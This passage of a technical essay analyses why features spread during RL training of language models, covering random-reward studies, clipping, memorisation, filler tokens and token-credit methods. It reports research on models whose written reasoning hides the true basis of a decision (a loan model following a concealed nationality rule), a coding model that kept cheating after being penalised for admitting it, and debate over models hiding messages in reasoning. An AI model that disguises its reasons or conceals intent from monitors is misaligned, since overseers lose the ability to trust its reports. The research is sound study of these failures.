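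AdamW also makes the size of the rewards nearly irrelevant. Fontana and colleagues show that multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the updates unchanged, provided there is no KL penalty and a small stabilising constant in the optimiser is negligible. Even a reward that contains no information can move a model a long way, because when the gradients are pure noise, independent from one step to the next, a typical step is still about 23% as large as it would be with a perfectly steady gradient.

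### Random rewards as a test

If a coin toss decides each reward, every feature is unrelated to reward. This is the extreme case of a noisy grader. When grading errors depend only on whether a response is correct, they multiply every feature's covariance with reward by the same factor, which Gupta and Joshi give as one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. With random rewards, this factor is zero. A phrase can't be reinforced through its association with a successful strategy, or through parameters it shares with one, because no strategy has a higher expected reward than any other.

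Random rewards also remove the average effects of length normalisation and standard-deviation scaling, because the average advantage is zero for every possible response. If a feature reliably becomes more common under random rewards, the cause must be chance, clipping over repeated steps or the behaviour of the optimiser.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained specially for mathematics. They used GRPO with sixteen responses per prompt and gave each response a reward of 1 with a probability of 50%. After 300 steps, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and by 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers that matched a common wrong answer.

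Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the responses given a random reward are correct, most of the penalised responses are correct too. The correctness of the rewarded responses therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work.

They also varied the probability of a reward. At 70%, 30% and 0.1%, accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points, although it took longer in some cases. With 64 prompts per batch, about one response per batch received a reward at 0.1%. The size of AdamW's updates depends little on the size of the gradient, which may help explain why such a sparse signal had any effect.

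The most visible change was in what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, where the model writes Python code and predicts the output because it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained code. Under random rewards, this share gradually rose to 95.6%. Averaged over several kinds of reward, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

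Other models mostly did not benefit. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the flawed rewards, but less reliably with random ones. Llama and OLMo2 models stayed about the same or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math, the gains from flawed rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training cutoff. Accuracy there changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

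### Did clipping cause the gains?

The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, with an argument similar to the calculation for the 90% phrase. A token with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, while a token at 2% reaches its limit at 2.4%. Clipping therefore holds back rare behaviour more than common behaviour. Code reasoning was already common in Qwen2.5-Math and was correlated with higher accuracy, so strengthening it raised the score.

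To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and code reasoning no longer increased reliably. Two of the methods used one update per batch, so the model had an eighth as many updates in total and less opportunity to change. The third deleted clipping from the objective. Those runs were erratic, and some improved substantially. The comparison suggests that clipping made the increase in code reasoning more consistent, but not that gains require clipping.

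Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare algorithms on the same kind of model. RLOO and REBEL, which approximates the natural gradient, left accuracy flat. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. They also found that, on a problem with two options that were equally good on average, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was initially more likely, while plain REINFORCE did not.

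The two-option result strongly supports the idea that clipping favours common choices, because that problem involves no reasoning or memorised answers. The language model results are harder to interpret. RLOO's flat curves suggest that noisy rewards alone don't guarantee large changes, but GRPO's opposite results show that its drift doesn't reliably improve reasoning. With so few seeds, neither result is a reliable guide to the average.

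In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) challenge the clipping explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Shao and colleagues' settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any time, and about 0.1% on average. They also derived a bound showing that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In repeated runs, accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it.

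The ratio of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks. Under random rewards the unclipped part averages zero, so its accumulated effect grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A correction that always pointed the same way would grow linearly and catch up after about 290 steps (17²), and Chen and colleagues' runs lasted 300. The bound limits the correction's size but not its direction, so it can't rule out a slow, consistent drift. The repeated runs are better evidence because they show that clipping is neither necessary for a gain nor enough to ensure one.

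There is more agreement about entropy. Chen and colleagues found that it fell with clipping and rose without it, and they argue that a fall in entropy doesn't by itself improve accuracy. The earlier result that drift lowers entropy on average doesn't rule out a rise, because it assumed that a feature's expected frequency stays constant. If random pushes move the feature's logit up and down equally, its average frequency moves towards 50%. For a choice between two options, such pushes raise entropy on average whenever one option has a probability above about 82%. A confident model can therefore become more random without clipping. Clipping counteracts this by limiting how much the rare option's probability can rise.

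Chen and colleagues argue that accurate models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce by accident. This may explain why strong models lose little accuracy, but not why their accuracy should rise, since random rewards penalise correct and incorrect answers as often as they reinforce them.

### Memorised answers, prompts and lucky runs

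A different explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the exact remaining text in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, both scored zero. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that neither model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

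They also found that part of the improvement on MATH-500 had little to do with either reasoning or memory. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower when its prompt uses the official chat template, a standard conversation format that this base model never learned. Much of the apparent gain brought the model back to the level it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several papers, arguing that gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what better prompting alone achieves.

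Memorisation probably inflated the MATH-500 scores, but it alone can't explain why updates with no average direction would make a model recall more answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a mechanism in which particular layers switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it classes a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumes that memorisation caused the improvements it sets out to explain.

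Gains also occur on problems that can't have leaked into the model's earlier training data. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Random rewards did little for checkpoints from the main pretraining stage. At a checkpoint shortly after the model moved to a more selective mixture of data, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of those runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the average gain. Across the twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 points.

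Chance alone can produce an average gain of this kind if the model can already solve the problems unreliably. A model that starts at 13.5% accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5. Suppose training moves the logit of a correct answer up by 2 in half the runs and down by 2 in the other half. Accuracy ends at about 54% in the first half and 2% in the second, so the average doubles to 28%.

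The same argument does not explain the increase in code reasoning, which started at 65%. From there, logit movements with no preferred direction would lower the average, so either Shao and colleagues' runs were lucky or something pushed code reasoning up. Accuracy rose at all four non-zero reward probabilities, which would happen by luck one time in sixteen if a rise and a fall were equally likely. This suggests more than luck, but there were only four runs, and the recovery from the chat template could have raised accuracy in all of them.

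Mao and colleagues ran two further experiments that show how much the results depend on the starting model and the prompt. In the first, they trained two neighbouring OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same two sets of saved responses, with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets, 4.5 points against 0.6 with one and 13.7 against 2.9 with the other. The difference must therefore lie in how the two models change given the same training signal.

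In the second, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one of 32 runs reached 68.5% on real problems, up from 20.5%. With random tokens alone, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since neither prompt contained a problem, the training can't have taught the model any mathematics. It more likely made the model better at switching to a suitable way of responding when it sees such an instruction, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be this superficial.

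Reports about the same model families conflict. Chen and colleagues found gains in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers, whereas Shao and colleagues found none in Llama. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes OLMo 3 as a model whose scores do not rise artificially under random rewards, but Mao and colleagues report large gains for some of its later training checkpoints. The studies used different checkpoints, prompts and benchmarks, and results vary so much between seeds that a few runs can support either conclusion. Comparing clipped and unclipped training over dozens of seeds, with the same number of updates, would most help settle the dispute over clipping, but nobody has done this yet.

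### Is code-style reasoning incidental?

Code reasoning is the best-known feature to rise under random rewards, but it is a poor example of a useless one. Its value depends on the model. Shao and colleagues compared accuracy with and without code before training. The last column sets the gains from a forced Python opening, mentioned earlier, beside its effect on two other models:

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change after forcing the opening |
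|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |

The middle columns mix different questions, so part of each gap may arise because a model uses code more often on easy or hard questions. Forcing the opening on every question avoids that problem. This amounts to the continuation test, and code passes it for the two Qwen2.5-Math models, so using code has a positive conditional advantage at the start of their responses.

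The editing test has a less clear result because the code reasoning determines the answer in only some responses. In one response that Shao and colleagues print, the model finds the distance between two points. It writes a program, predicts an output of about 10.817, and then gives the exact answer, 3√13. Deleting the program would probably not change that answer. In other responses the predicted output is itself the answer, so deleting the code would remove the step that produced it.

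The increase in code use also does not account for the whole improvement. Code use rose from 65% to 95.6%, and multiplying that increase by the 25.9-point gap in accuracy gives about 8 of the 21.4 points gained. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python, training on common wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500, though not on harder benchmarks. With the same restriction, rewarding any response with an answer in the required format no longer helped. They suggest that training also reduced other faults, such as repetition.

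The effect of rewarding code directly also depends on how the model uses the code. When Shao and colleagues rewarded every response that contained the word "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers within 20 steps, and its accuracy rose. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the grader accepted any response that was correct or contained the same word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a reliable grader, because the model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem.

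Under random rewards, useful and useless responses were equally likely to be rewarded, so the usefulness of code can't explain why code became more common. It can explain why accuracy improved once that had happened. With correct rewards, by contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code reasoning increased quickly at first, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. In Qwen2.5-7B, where responses with code were less accurate from the start, code became rarer under correct rewards but not under random ones.

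## How can one tell whether a reinforced feature was useful?

A training log can show that a phrase became more common, but a useful habit, a stock phrase that accompanies a good strategy and a run of luck can all produce the same upward curve. Telling them apart takes experiments on the responses or on the training run itself. The results to expect for a phrase that has risen depend on the cause:

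| Why the phrase rose | Success gap within a prompt | Success gap within a strategy | Deleting it lowers success | Inserting it raises success | Rises with other seeds | Rises with an unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps directly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It follows a good strategy | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It leads the model into a good strategy | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
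| It shares parameters with a good strategy | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A detail of the algorithm favours it | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chance | No | No | No | No | Varies | Varies |

Real cases can mix several causes, and there are exceptions. For instance, the check that a model added mostly to bad attempts helped every attempt that included it, but within the prompt, attempts with the check succeeded at the same rate as attempts without it.

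Comparing success rates with and without a phrase within one strategy takes many responses when the phrase and a strategy usually occur together, because few responses have one without the other. In the running example, only 10% of A responses lack the phrase and only 10% of B responses contain it. If the phrase lowered success by 10 percentage points within each strategy, it would take about 700 responses to the prompt for the measured effect to reach twice its standard error.

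Deleting the phrase from finished responses is more efficient, since each response serves as its own comparison. But a model may do worse after an edit because the edited text is unfamiliar. Also testing versions that replace the phrase with neutral text of the same length helps separate the effect of the phrase's wording from the effect of editing.

An insertion test should compare continuations of the same prefix, some starting with the phrase and others starting with whatever else the model would write. Otherwise, differences in the preceding text could account for the result.

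When researchers repeat a training run, they should choose the phrase before looking at the new runs. A phrase whose frequency is equally likely to drift up or down would become more common in all five of five new runs about 3% of the time. The original run doesn't count, because someone picked the phrase for having become more common in it.

To check whether bias in the training algorithm made a feature more common, researchers can repeat the run with leave-one-out advantages, the same divisor for every token, no scaling by the standard deviation, and one update per batch. They should keep the total number of updates the same, because a shorter run would reduce any rise in the feature's frequency, whatever its cause.

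If the phrase still becomes more common across seeds and has no success gap, shared parameters are the most likely explanation. The earlier comparison of the original and trained models at the same prefix can support this, because shared parameters make the phrase more likely at that prefix in the trained model.

A step that was useful early in training may be redundant by the end, and a phrase that first spread by luck may have become useful by then. Tests meant to explain why a phrase became more common should therefore use checkpoints saved while it was spreading.

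### Regression and the unmeasured strategy

The regression method that biologists use for correlated traits can make the comparison within strategies for several features at once. Let $f$ be 1 if a response contains the phrase and $a$ be 1 if it uses strategy A, and fit

$$r = c_x + \beta_f f + \beta_a a + \text{error}.$$

Each prompt has its own constant $c_x$, which removes differences in difficulty between prompts. The coefficient $\beta_f$ then measures the direct association between the phrase and success among responses to the same prompt that use the same strategy.

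In the running example, a regression on the phrase alone gives $\beta_f = 0.12/0.25 = 0.48$. With the strategy included, the coefficients solve

$$0.25\,\beta_f + 0.20\,\beta_a = 0.12, \qquad 0.20\,\beta_f + 0.25\,\beta_a = 0.15.$$

The numbers on the left are the variances of the phrase and the strategy (0.25 each) and their covariance (0.20), and those on the right are the covariance of each with reward. The solution is $\beta_f = 0$ and $\beta_a = 0.6$, so the phrase is associated with success only through strategy A. Responses with the phrase are 80 percentage points more likely to use A, and 0.8 × 0.6 accounts for the full 0.48.

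If the regression omits the strategy, it attributes the full 48 points to the phrase. Including a rough measure of the strategy only partly fixes this. Suppose a classifier labels the strategy correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the phrase. The label and the phrase then each get a coefficient of about 0.29, because the phrase is also a 90% accurate sign of the strategy. A positive coefficient on the phrase may therefore mean only that the phrase carries information about the strategy that the label missed.

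Including the strategy in the regression can also hide a real effect of the phrase. If the phrase comes first and leads the model to choose strategy A, inserting the phrase raises success, but its coefficient is zero because the regression holds the strategy fixed. The analyst has to decide whether to measure the phrase's direct effect or its total effect before choosing which variables to include.

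### The loan-application experiment

In a small experiment, Arditi and colleagues (*Do models say what they learn?*, 2025) applied several of these tests to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to approve or reject fictional loan applicants. The model earned most of its reward for following a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

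The model learned this rule within about 150 steps, and its recommendations matched the rule for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It never gave nationality as a reason, though it mentioned it in 43.9% of its responses, up from 42.8% before training, usually while summarising the application. Its other arguments changed to fit the decision. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it called a $1,090 deficit a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

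Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. With training, the model came to cite the deciding attribute more often under some rules and less often under others. It tended to cite the attribute more often if, in their measurements before training, responses that relied on it were correct more often than other responses, and less often if the correlation was negative.

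*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) explains this with two opposite rules. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants whose income exceeds their expenses, a model that reasons about net income will usually reach the rewarded answer. If the rule is to approve only applicants who spend more than they earn, the same sensible reasoning leads to the wrong answer, and the model does better when it ignores or downplays net income.

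Suppose the model relies on net income in half of its responses, and is right 80% of the time when it does and 50% of the time when it doesn't. The covariance between relying on net income and success is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If the rule is reversed, the 80% becomes 20% and the covariance becomes −0.075. Net income decides the reward in both cases, but training pushes the model to discuss it under the first rule and avoid it under the second.

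The experiment is only a rough test of the covariance rule. Arditi and colleagues calculated the correlations across applicants, so the correlations may partly reflect which applications prompted the model to discuss an attribute. The changes were also modest, and another language model judged whether each response relied on the attribute. Under the rule that favoured negative net income, the trained model often described surpluses as too small and deficits as negligible. The judge counted this as relying on net income, although the reasoning was inconsistent across applicants.

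### Did the loan model need its reasoning?

Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar answers without writing any reasoning, and Arditi ran the test:

| How the model answered | Recommendations that matched the nationality rule |
|---|---|
| With its usual reasoning | 99.5% |
| Immediately, with the original instructions | 73.6% |
| Immediately, with instructions that asked only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

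Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial, left over from earlier training and no longer useful. He attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But random guessing would match the rule half the time, so the model kept only about 48% of its advantage over chance with the original instructions and 63% with the new ones. Either the unfamiliar format or the missing reasoning may account for the loss.

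Another test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the reasoning still influenced the recommendation when it was present. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application and kept the reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model usually followed the reasoning over the application. The share fell to 75% when the model could add to the finished reasoning, and to about 37% when it had only the first half and wrote the rest itself.

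These results are compatible if nationality could affect the model's recommendation either directly or by leading the model to write favourable or unfavourable reasoning, which it then followed. Without reasoning, nationality often affected the recommendation directly. If the reasoning conflicted with this direct effect, the model usually followed the reasoning.

Whether the reasoning was incidental therefore depends on which feature one tests. The overall verdict was not incidental, because reversing it would probably have changed the recommendation. The particular excuse, such as the applicant's age or a small deficit, could well have been incidental, since another excuse with the same verdict might have worked as well.

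A commenter on the experiment argues that the model decides first and then uses its reasoning as a convenient place to store the decision. He expects the model to rely on this less with longer or more varied training, because reading the nationality directly is less error-prone. Arditi agrees that the reasoning works like a store, but nobody has tested the prediction. Another commenter, writing under Biddulph's post, describes a different experiment in which a model learned to inflate expense claims while its reasoning remained innocuous. The model kept inflating claims even after the commenter deleted the reasoning.

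### Would ordinary training remove useless text?

Biddulph's broader theory is that written reasoning and direct answering compete during training. Reasoning may earn more reward at first. Once the model can answer equally well without it, reasoning no longer correlates with success, so the reward creates no pressure to strengthen or remove it.

One commenter on the post doubts that this happens much in practice, and expects training to eliminate most useless text if the reward depends only on outcomes, long responses are penalised, and the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Some of Biddulph's examples do not meet these conditions. In one, OpenAI penalised a coding model for admitting that it planned to cheat, and the model began to write long attempts at a real solution before cheating anyway.

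The loan experiment used familiar prompts but had no length penalty. It also gave a small reward for placing reasoning between designated tags. Omitting the reasoning section would have lowered the model's reward, so the fact that the model kept the section is not evidence that training doesn't remove useless text.

Biddulph agrees that a length penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning, because it makes useless text slightly harmful. Like the stock phrase that lowered success, such text could still spread at first along with a good strategy, but it would decline later.

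GRPO can make even a tiny penalty powerful. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus $\lambda$ times the response's length $L_i$. In a group where every response is correct, the advantages are

$$A_i = \frac{-\lambda(L_i-\bar L)}{\lambda\,\text{std}(L)} = -\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\text{std}(L)}.$$

The size of the penalty cancels out. A group that would otherwise have had no effect now favours short responses, with weights as large as those that favour correct responses in a mixed group.

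A length penalty can also remove useful text. Suppose a check raises success from 98% to 100%, appears in half of the responses and adds 100 tokens, while response lengths have a standard deviation of 500 tokens. With groups of eight and a very small penalty, the groups that contain a failure push the check up by about 0.013 on average. The groups with no failures push it down by about 0.04, so training gradually removes the check. Without the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a small enough penalty would leave the check in place.

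The dispute over length penalties is mainly about what would replace the lost text. Biddulph advises against a penalty because it could encourage a model to pack its reasoning into a code that people can't read. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose argument a commenter cites, wants models to write freely because a habit of choosing words carefully could also help them avoid suspicion. Lukas Finnveden, by contrast, argues that a longer text has more room for a hidden message, since each word needs to carry less of it. Biddulph adds that leftover reasoning, like fossils, can be an informative but unreliable record of how the model used to reach its answers.

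### Training without any reasoning

Answering immediately is a harsh test for a model that has always reasoned first. A fairer comparison is with a second model trained to answer directly from the beginning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* on 40 automatically graded tasks, including geometry, logic puzzles and operations on grids of numbers.

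They also measured how much each trained model's answer depended on its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model would give its original answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens. Their measure of causal importance is the average difference between these probabilities and the final one:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

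where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A value near zero means that the answer was about equally likely wherever they cut the reasoning. A second measure, sufficiency, records whether another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question.

The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model had in effect chosen its answer before it started to reason.

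The measure alone doesn't establish whether a reinforced feature was useful, because a low score can mean that the early reasoning settled the answer and the rest was redundant. Suppose the first tenth of the reasoning raises the probability of the answer from 1% to 100%, and the rest changes nothing. The score would still be below 0.1, because it averages over the whole text.

On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned finished about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than the models trained to answer directly. On the remaining tasks, they finished 18 points more accurate. So on the first set of tasks, reasoning was unnecessary for learning as well as for answering. The models kept reasoning anyway, as one would expect when the reasoning text has no conditional advantage and length is not penalized.

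Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning, using eight tasks where both measures had been near zero. Causal importance ended at around 0.4 with 64 examples, compared with 0.05 without them. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to at least 50% with the larger sets of examples. This suggests that the original model lacked a useful way to reason about these tasks.

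The other remedy was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Both measures improved while accuracy stayed about the same. But the causal importance term rewards the model for being unable to answer until it has reasoned, whether or not the reasoning improves the answer. A high score after such training shows that the answer depends on the reasoning, but doesn't show that the reasoning helps.

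### Odd and illegible reasoning

Some reasoning models write passages that look like gibberish before giving a normal answer. These passages could plausibly be an incidental feature, but the first thing to check is whether training produced them.

An earlier study by Arun Jose found much illegible reasoning when DeepSeek-R1 answered graduate-level science questions. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) ran the same code with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, no response scored above 5, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. Most of the gibberish therefore probably came from a faulty installation of the model. Jose accepted this criticism but thought his results for the reasoning model QwQ might still hold.

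In the removal test, Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately. Wrong answers increased by 36%, which suggests that some of the reasoning after that point was useful. But the cut also removed any sensible reasoning that came later, so the increase doesn't show that the odd words themselves helped. Cutting in smaller pieces gave similar results, but that doesn't solve this problem.

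A better test would delete only the odd words. Even then, the model might do worse because it is used to seeing them. Researchers could control for this by training one copy of a model on the edited reasoning and another on the original, then comparing their accuracy.

Jose also sampled 100 responses to each question and compared legibility with correctness. The correlation was positive on some questions and negative on others, and averaged only 0.06. Because this comparison is within questions, the covariance rule applies to it directly. If the same had been true throughout QwQ's training, updates would have made illegible text more likely on some questions and less likely on others, with little overall effect. This result doesn't explain how the illegible text first arose.

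Such comparisons can also mislead if they ignore length. When another researcher gave QwQ complete saved passages of reasoning, the more illegible passages led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after accounting for their length.

Even meaningless text can help a model, because each additional token gives it more computation before it has to answer. Redwood Research's *recent llms can use filler tokens* tested Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems that it had to answer without reasoning. Placing filler such as a string of consecutive numbers before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. A drop in accuracy after deleting gibberish could therefore come from the lost computation. Replacing the gibberish with unrelated filler of the same length would show whether its wording mattered.

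### Nonsense that seemed to do nothing

In another experiment, researchers tried to make models produce nonsense. They trained small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on school mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. They also added a bonus for unpredictable text. The models began to insert stray words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" while their accuracy held steady or rose. The reasoning between these words remained coherent and seemed unaffected by them.

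Several of the same words appeared in runs with different random seeds, so chance alone probably does not explain them. The bonus directly rewarded unpredictability, and little or no nonsense appeared in this setup without the bonus or at a lower temperature. But some appeared even without the bonus in longer training on a broader set of problems.

The researchers judged the nonsense useless mainly by reading it, and they did not compare models trained with and without it. In their clearest case, they rewarded a model for differing from its original version. The model solved problems normally, then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks after the solution, too late to affect the reasoning.

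Text that starts out incidental could later become useful, like the phrase that spread by luck and then gained a conditional advantage. For instance, a model could come to use a stray word to mark a change of approach. This would reconcile findings that odd text does nothing in short experiments with findings that removing it does harm in heavily trained models.

None of these experiments tested that sequence. Testing it would require saving checkpoints throughout a run and repeating the deletion, replacement and insertion tests at each one. If the word was incidental at first, the tests should show no effect while it is spreading and an effect only later. Testing only the final model can't distinguish this history from one in which the word was useful all along.

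### What finer credit can correct

Instead of testing features after training, one can give less credit to unimportant tokens during training. Li and colleagues do this with outcome-grounded advantage reshaping, which scores each token using the measure described earlier of how much it influences the model's final answer. The method gives low-scoring tokens less than the response's usual weight and high-scoring tokens more, then rescales the weights to keep their average within the response the same.

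Masking every token in turn made training 4.2 times as slow per token, even when the software processed the masked versions together. A cheaper version estimates every token's influence from a single gradient calculation and took 1.4 times as long as GRPO:

| Average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| More weight on uncertain tokens | 52.5% | 57.9% |
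| Reshaping, gradient estimate | 53.2% | 59.2% |
| Reshaping, masking | 53.7% | 59.5% |

The balance between reducing and increasing weights affected performance. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the best balanced version in that comparison scored 91.2%, compared with 90.5% for GRPO. A version that only reduced weights scored 85.2%, and one that only increased them became unstable and scored 81.5%.

These gains suggest that the method directs updates towards tokens worth training. However, Li and colleagues did not measure whether useless features became rarer, and neither did the studies of STAPO's masking or Cheng and colleagues' batching changes. Better accuracy is therefore not evidence that any of these methods removes useless features.

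Even perfect token credit would not stop training from reinforcing a phrase along with a strategy. If each token's weight were exactly its conditional advantage, the updates would be less noisy but their average would stay the same, so the phrase in the running example would still gain 0.03η in the first step. If the phrase follows the strategy, reshaping could even speed up this gain, because some of the weight taken from the phrase would go to the tokens that choose the strategy.

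Reshaping could have more effect if the phrase comes first. Masking the phrase while keeping the later text would leave the answer almost unchanged, so the method would give the phrase little credit even though it leads the model to A. If the useless phrase got no credit at all, its frequency would stay at 50% in the first step. But strategy A would gain only about 0.0024η, compared with 0.0264η under ordinary credit, before any rescaling of the weights. The model would therefore learn the better strategy about eleven times more slowly at first.

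Reshaping can also create new biases. Suppose that after choosing strategy A, a model uses two phrases equally often, neither of which affects success, and the method gives one a weight of 1 and the other 0.5. The average advantage after A is 0.3, so the push towards the first phrase is 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.15) = 0.0375. Length normalisation causes the same problem.

A token's influence also doesn't show whether the token helped, since a misleading step can change the model's answer as much as a helpful one. If the response recovers from a misleading step and succeeds, the method strengthens that step more than GRPO would. Li and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's own answers may not match changes in the grade, and that placeholder tokens create text unlike the model's usual input.

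Finer credit assignment therefore mainly reduces the noise in a useless feature's updates. To stop the phrase from spreading along with a good strategy, a developer would have to penalise the phrase or break its link with the strategy, for instance by fine-tuning the model on examples that use strategy A without the phrase.
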